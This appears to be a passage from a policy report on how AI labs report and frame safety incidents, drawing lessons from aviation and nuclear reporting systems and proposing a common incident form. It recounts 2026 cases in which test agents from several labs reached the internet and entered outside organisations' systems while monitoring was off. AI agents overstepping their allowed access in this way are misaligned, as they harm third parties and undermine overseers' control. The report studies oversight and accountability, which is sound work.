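Almost no rules cover how AI labs compare themselves with rivals. The closest is in SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's list of differences from OpenAI was mostly accurate and concerned incidents far less serious than a catastrophe, so the ban probably would not have applied. An AI lab can therefore advertise its models as safer than a rival's on the day it discloses a break-in, without the kind of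 evidence a drug company would need for a similar claim.

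## Which structures would support honest learning among AI labs?

Current laws affect when labs report a failure far more than how they describe it. Aviation and nuclear power have older arrangements for getting companies to admit mistakes, and AI labs have tried outside investigations and tests of each other's models. Each arrangement reduces some forms of competitive framing but not others.

### Confidential reports to a neutral body

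In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over receiving the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, mechanics "or any other person" to report actual or potential safety problems.

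NASA removes the names of people and companies from each report before adding it to its public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid the penalty if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The finding that the pilot broke a rule still stands, as the law firm Shackelford explains in *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

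NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to the programme's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. Some of the growth comes from more air traffic and easier online filing, but the numbers are good evidence that people trust NASA with their mistakes. They don't measure how many crashes the reports have prevented.

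For AI, a system like this would mainly bring out failures that would otherwise go unreported. It would also make it hard for labs to compare themselves with rivals, because readers wouldn't know which lab had failed. The most useful feature to copy may be that individuals file the reports. In late May 2026, some OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. With a NASA-style system, any of them, or an engineer at a supplier such as Irregular, could have reported it without asking the company's lawyers.

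Anonymity is hard to keep with so few labs, but a neutral body could help by publishing only the fault and the check other labs should run, such as "an internal service gave supposedly sealed agents a route to the internet; test yours". That would give another lab enough to act on, and the description could fit almost any lab.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. They point out that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A confidential channel can't force companies that withhold information to take part, which is one reason to run it alongside mandatory reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed a similar combination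 after examining reporting systems in other industries.

### Peer pressure behind closed doors

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 also followed a near miss elsewhere. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve had stuck open as at Three Mile Island, and the operators had made the same mistake of reducing the emergency cooling water. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues about the incident, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

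American nuclear operators realised that one company's accident could close all their plants, and by the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant roughly every two years and grade it. Chief executives hear about one another's performance at private meetings, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

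The pressure can be severe. In 1987, the government shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators fell asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In early 1988, INPO sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the top executives soon left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government had also tightened its own rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid that neither INPO nor government inspectors had noticed.

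Closed-door review discourages self-serving blame and doubtful claims of early discovery. An executive who attributes a failure to bad luck has to convince people who run similar plants and have inspected the executive's own, and there are no customers present to impress.

The drawback is that the public can't read INPO's inspection reports. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to release INPO reports it held. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, partly because companies might share less if the government released what they had volunteered. If AI labs copied INPO exactly, people whose systems a model had broken into might never learn what the labs had concluded about the break-in.

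INPO also had an easier task, because most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies and had no reason to hide weaknesses from one another. AI labs compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see unreleased models and training methods. Staff inspectors who don't work for any lab could keep these trade secrets from rivals. The closest existing body to INPO, the Frontier Model Forum, circulates notices among its members but is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". INPO could also rely on a government regulator with the power to close a plant, whereas the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan would have no government oversight.

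### Investigators the company can't overrule

After a plane crash, the airline and the manufacturer help investigate but don't write the report. Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation makes the country where the crash happened responsible for the investigation. Its sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a public final report within a year if they can. Countries that took part may comment on a draft and can have any comments the investigators reject attached to the report.

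American investigators also restrict what companies say during an investigation. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. In June, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) responded by cutting off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI published explanations of the 2026 break-ins that later proved incomplete, but nobody could have penalized them in this way.

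The labs have invited METR to investigate, in OpenAI's case with Redwood Research. The agreements give the investigators much less power:

| | Air crash under Annex 13 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | The government, which has a duty to | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Scope | Set by the investigators | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | The four break-ins, with access to transcripts from other periods |
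| Access | Unrestricted, by law, to wreckage and records | Data that OpenAI supplied; conversations with nine researchers | "Wide-ranging", including employees, who may share confidential information |
| Duration | As long as it takes; one year is the target | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, longer if both sides agree |
| Control over publication | The investigators | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Not stated in Anthropic's summary of the terms |

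In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI calls the same work an "independent investigation". Both descriptions are partly true. OpenAI could veto any question, but six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had publicly proposed the day before the agreement.

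OpenAI was also fairly flexible. At first it gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose using a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The agreed period began on 26 June, early enough to include the ignored alert of 27 June and the outage of 5 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

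OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but METR's private report contained more than 100. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the published report left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Every investigator should make similar disclosures because they help readers judge how independent the work was.

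An investigator who works by invitation has to worry about being invited back, as METR admitted. That worry would mostly disappear if labs couldn't refuse an investigation. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. It could hire outside experts such as METR. Investigations would begin only after clearly defined triggers and stay limited to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

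Compulsory investigation might make labs less cooperative. OpenAI's researchers talked freely to METR at short notice, but employees who faced a subpoena might bring lawyers and say as little as possible. The NTSB manages this risk by keeping lawyers off its investigative teams and avoiding questions of liability. American law also prohibits using the agency's conclusions about a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI board could also start without subpoena power, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, and gain legal powers later.

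Independent investigation is the best remedy for misplaced blame and exaggerated claims of discovery, because someone outside the lab checks the logs and dates. It would do little about incidents that labs don't disclose unless investigators could learn of them without the lab's help. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the AI framework the White House showed to companies in August had no process for public incident reporting.

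### Can a safe harbour avoid protecting negligence?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used against the reporter in specified ways. It mainly leads labs to report failures they would otherwise keep quiet about, though they may also be franker about their own mistakes if a plaintiff can't quote what they say.

Denmark provides some evidence that such promises work. In 2001, a new law required air traffic controllers to report near misses, but kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the increase almost certainly came from controllers reporting more incidents, rather than from flying becoming more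 dangerous. But because the law also made reporting compulsory, it is unclear what the promise of confidentiality and protection would have achieved alone.

The obvious worry is that a careless lab could confess and escape the consequences. How serious this is depends on what the promise covers. In an invented example, a lab's model causes 100 points of damage to another company. If the lab stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the victim will prove its case anyway, and the lab would then pay 100 points in damages and a 50-point penalty for concealment:

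- Silence costs the lab 0.2 × 150 = 30 points on average.
- Reporting without protection costs 100 points, because the report proves the victim's case. The lab stays silent.
- Reporting with full immunity costs nothing. The lab reports, but the victim gets no compensation, and carelessness becomes cheap.
- Reporting under a rule that only bars the report itself as evidence costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 points. The lab reports.

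Under the last rule, the victim can expect 20 points in compensation, the same as if the lab had stayed silent. The lab is still liable for its carelessness, and other labs learn about the failure. The rule's weakness is that a report also helps the victim find evidence. If that raises the chance of proving the case above 30%, the lab would again expect to pay less by staying silent, so the penalty for concealment would have to rise too.

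Aviation limits its protection differently, by waiving penalties only for inadvertent violations, and the authorities interpret "inadvertent" strictly. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB agreed that a pilot's conduct wasn't deliberate but still refused to treat it as inadvertent. This strictness denies the waiver to reckless pilots, but pilots who can't predict whether they qualify may decide not to report. An AI law could avoid this problem by protecting the report whatever the lab's state of mind and leaving courts to judge the conduct from other evidence.

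IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they get back gradually as long as they participate in good faith. The deposit would give labs a reason to keep reporting after the first embarrassing case. Someone would still have to detect bad faith, which is hard when a lab holds all the records.

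### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment, with some of the usual outside safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but that another OpenAI model, o3, behaved as well as Claude or better in many tests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

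Having labs test each other's models is the only structure here that directly addresses comparisons with rivals, because it can replace a lab's opinion of a competitor with a measurement. OpenAI and Anthropic each published favorable results about the other's models, which is some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI also used its post to mention that its new model, GPT-5, had improved on several of the weaknesses. And shortly before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use, though it promised to keep allowing safety tests. The arrangement therefore depends on goodwill, which is limited between the two companies.

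A lab that writes the test can choose one that suits its own model, even without meaning to, because it knows that model's habits best. Labs could reduce this bias by exchanging tests and running each one on every model under the same settings. In September 2026, Anthropic built a simulation inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI built one based on the Mythos 5 incident and both labs ran both simulations, the results would be much better evidence of whose models are safer than Anthropic's list of differences was.

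An outside evaluator may do this even better. The UK's AISI, which had no model of its own to sell, ran several labs' models on the same hacking challenge, so readers could compare how often each model went beyond the test. Labs could also give such an evaluator unreleased models that they would never hand to a competitor. This matters because several of the models in the 2026 incidents were unreleased.

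### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September 2026, the day Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins, the think tank GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that the American and European rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports, investigates or learns from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Its recommendations cover most of the structures described here:

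| Recommendation | Framing it would counter |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Silence |
| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | Silence |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | Blame; claims of early discovery |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Silence |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Blame; claims of early discovery |
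| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Silence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Little, directly |

The second recommendation would have made the most difference in 2026, since all the break-ins happened during tests. Attribution presumably means tracing an agent back to its developer, which Hugging Face couldn't do when it announced the attack. If victims could identify the developer, a lab would have much less to gain by waiting to disclose an attack.

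Preserving data may matter almost as much. The transcripts METR received had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available, so METR had to estimate them. Without reliable timestamps, an investigator can't tell when the first warning appeared or check a company's claim that it acted quickly.

The last recommendation is the most important for learning, though it barely addresses how labs frame their failures. Even an honest report to California's officials may never reach other labs. Sharing the lessons across the industry would solve this, and checking whether labs have made their promised repairs would make it harder for them to win praise for promises alone.

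None of the seven deals with comparisons between labs. A company could comply with all of them and still publish a blog post claiming that a rival's failure was much worse. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, come slightly closer to addressing this. They warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable without standards for incident reports and post-incident analyses. They also want strong conflict-of-interest rules and reporting by companies throughout the supply chain, which would include suppliers such as Irregular.

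### A common incident form

Such a standard could begin with a single page. The form below covers the seven questions another lab needs answered and has an extra row for comparisons. Its entries come from what Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, so they leave out what the company learned later.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Initial report, 30 July 2026 | – |
| What happened | In six test runs, three Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of production data. | Established |
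| Conditions | Hacking exercises. Prompts said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search. Misuse filters and monitoring were off; the models' own safety training was in place. | Established |
| How often | 6 of 141,006 runs that could have had internet access | Provisional |
| | Runs that did have access; search method; share of cases the search could have missed | Not stated |
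| Detection | Anthropic's own search, which OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted | Established |
| | Earliest event to discovery: 85 to 114 days. Discovery to first notice to victims: 3 days. | Established |
| Failed safeguards | No full check of routes to the internet; no live monitoring; too little review of logs | Established |
| Changes | Done: stopped all hacking tests. Planned: wider monitoring, better search tools, stricter checks on suppliers. | Established |
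| Cause: setup | An open internet connection that neither company knew about | Established |
| Cause: model | Models mistook real systems for simulated ones. The only evidence is their written reasoning. | Provisional |
| Cause: training | Not yet examined | Unknown |
| Comparison with other labs | None, because nobody had tested both labs' models alike | – |

The delay is a range because Anthropic gave only a month, April, for the earliest incidents. Discovery on 24 July came 85 days after 30 April and 114 days after 1 April.

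The form keeps nearly everything an engineer could use. It replaces the word "proactive" with the trigger and the dates, so readers can judge for themselves. It also omits Anthropic's list of four differences from OpenAI, but this loses little of practical value because the most useful difference, the open connection, still appears as a cause. If OpenAI had filled in the same form, readers could have compared the two companies' delays.

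The form would have made some of the later corrections easier. When Anthropic withdrew its first explanation in September, it would only have had to change one provisional entry. A blank entry for the search method would have prompted readers to ask in July about the automated search that missed the fourth incident. Once that incident was found, a second version of the form would have raised the number of runs from six to seven and the longest delay from about three months to about seven months.

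The form would also have shown how little could be concluded from the newest model's decision to stop. The model had stopped in its one run, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true stopping rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Anthropic warned that there were so few cases, but still listed the stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism". Readers who had seen the range would not have been surprised that the model seldom stopped promptly in later re-runs.

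A lab could still misuse the form by marking its preferred explanation as established. It would help to count a cause as established only if evidence other than the model's own statements supports it and someone outside the lab could repeat the check. The open connection would count as established under this rule, since Irregular could confirm it, but the models' supposed false belief would not.

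A lab could still publish a flattering blog post alongside the form. The law bars drug companies from claiming without evidence that their products are safer than a competitor's, and nobody has proposed an equivalent rule for AI labs. But journalists, customers and rival engineers could check the post against the form, and a lab that left the awkward rows blank would have to explain why.
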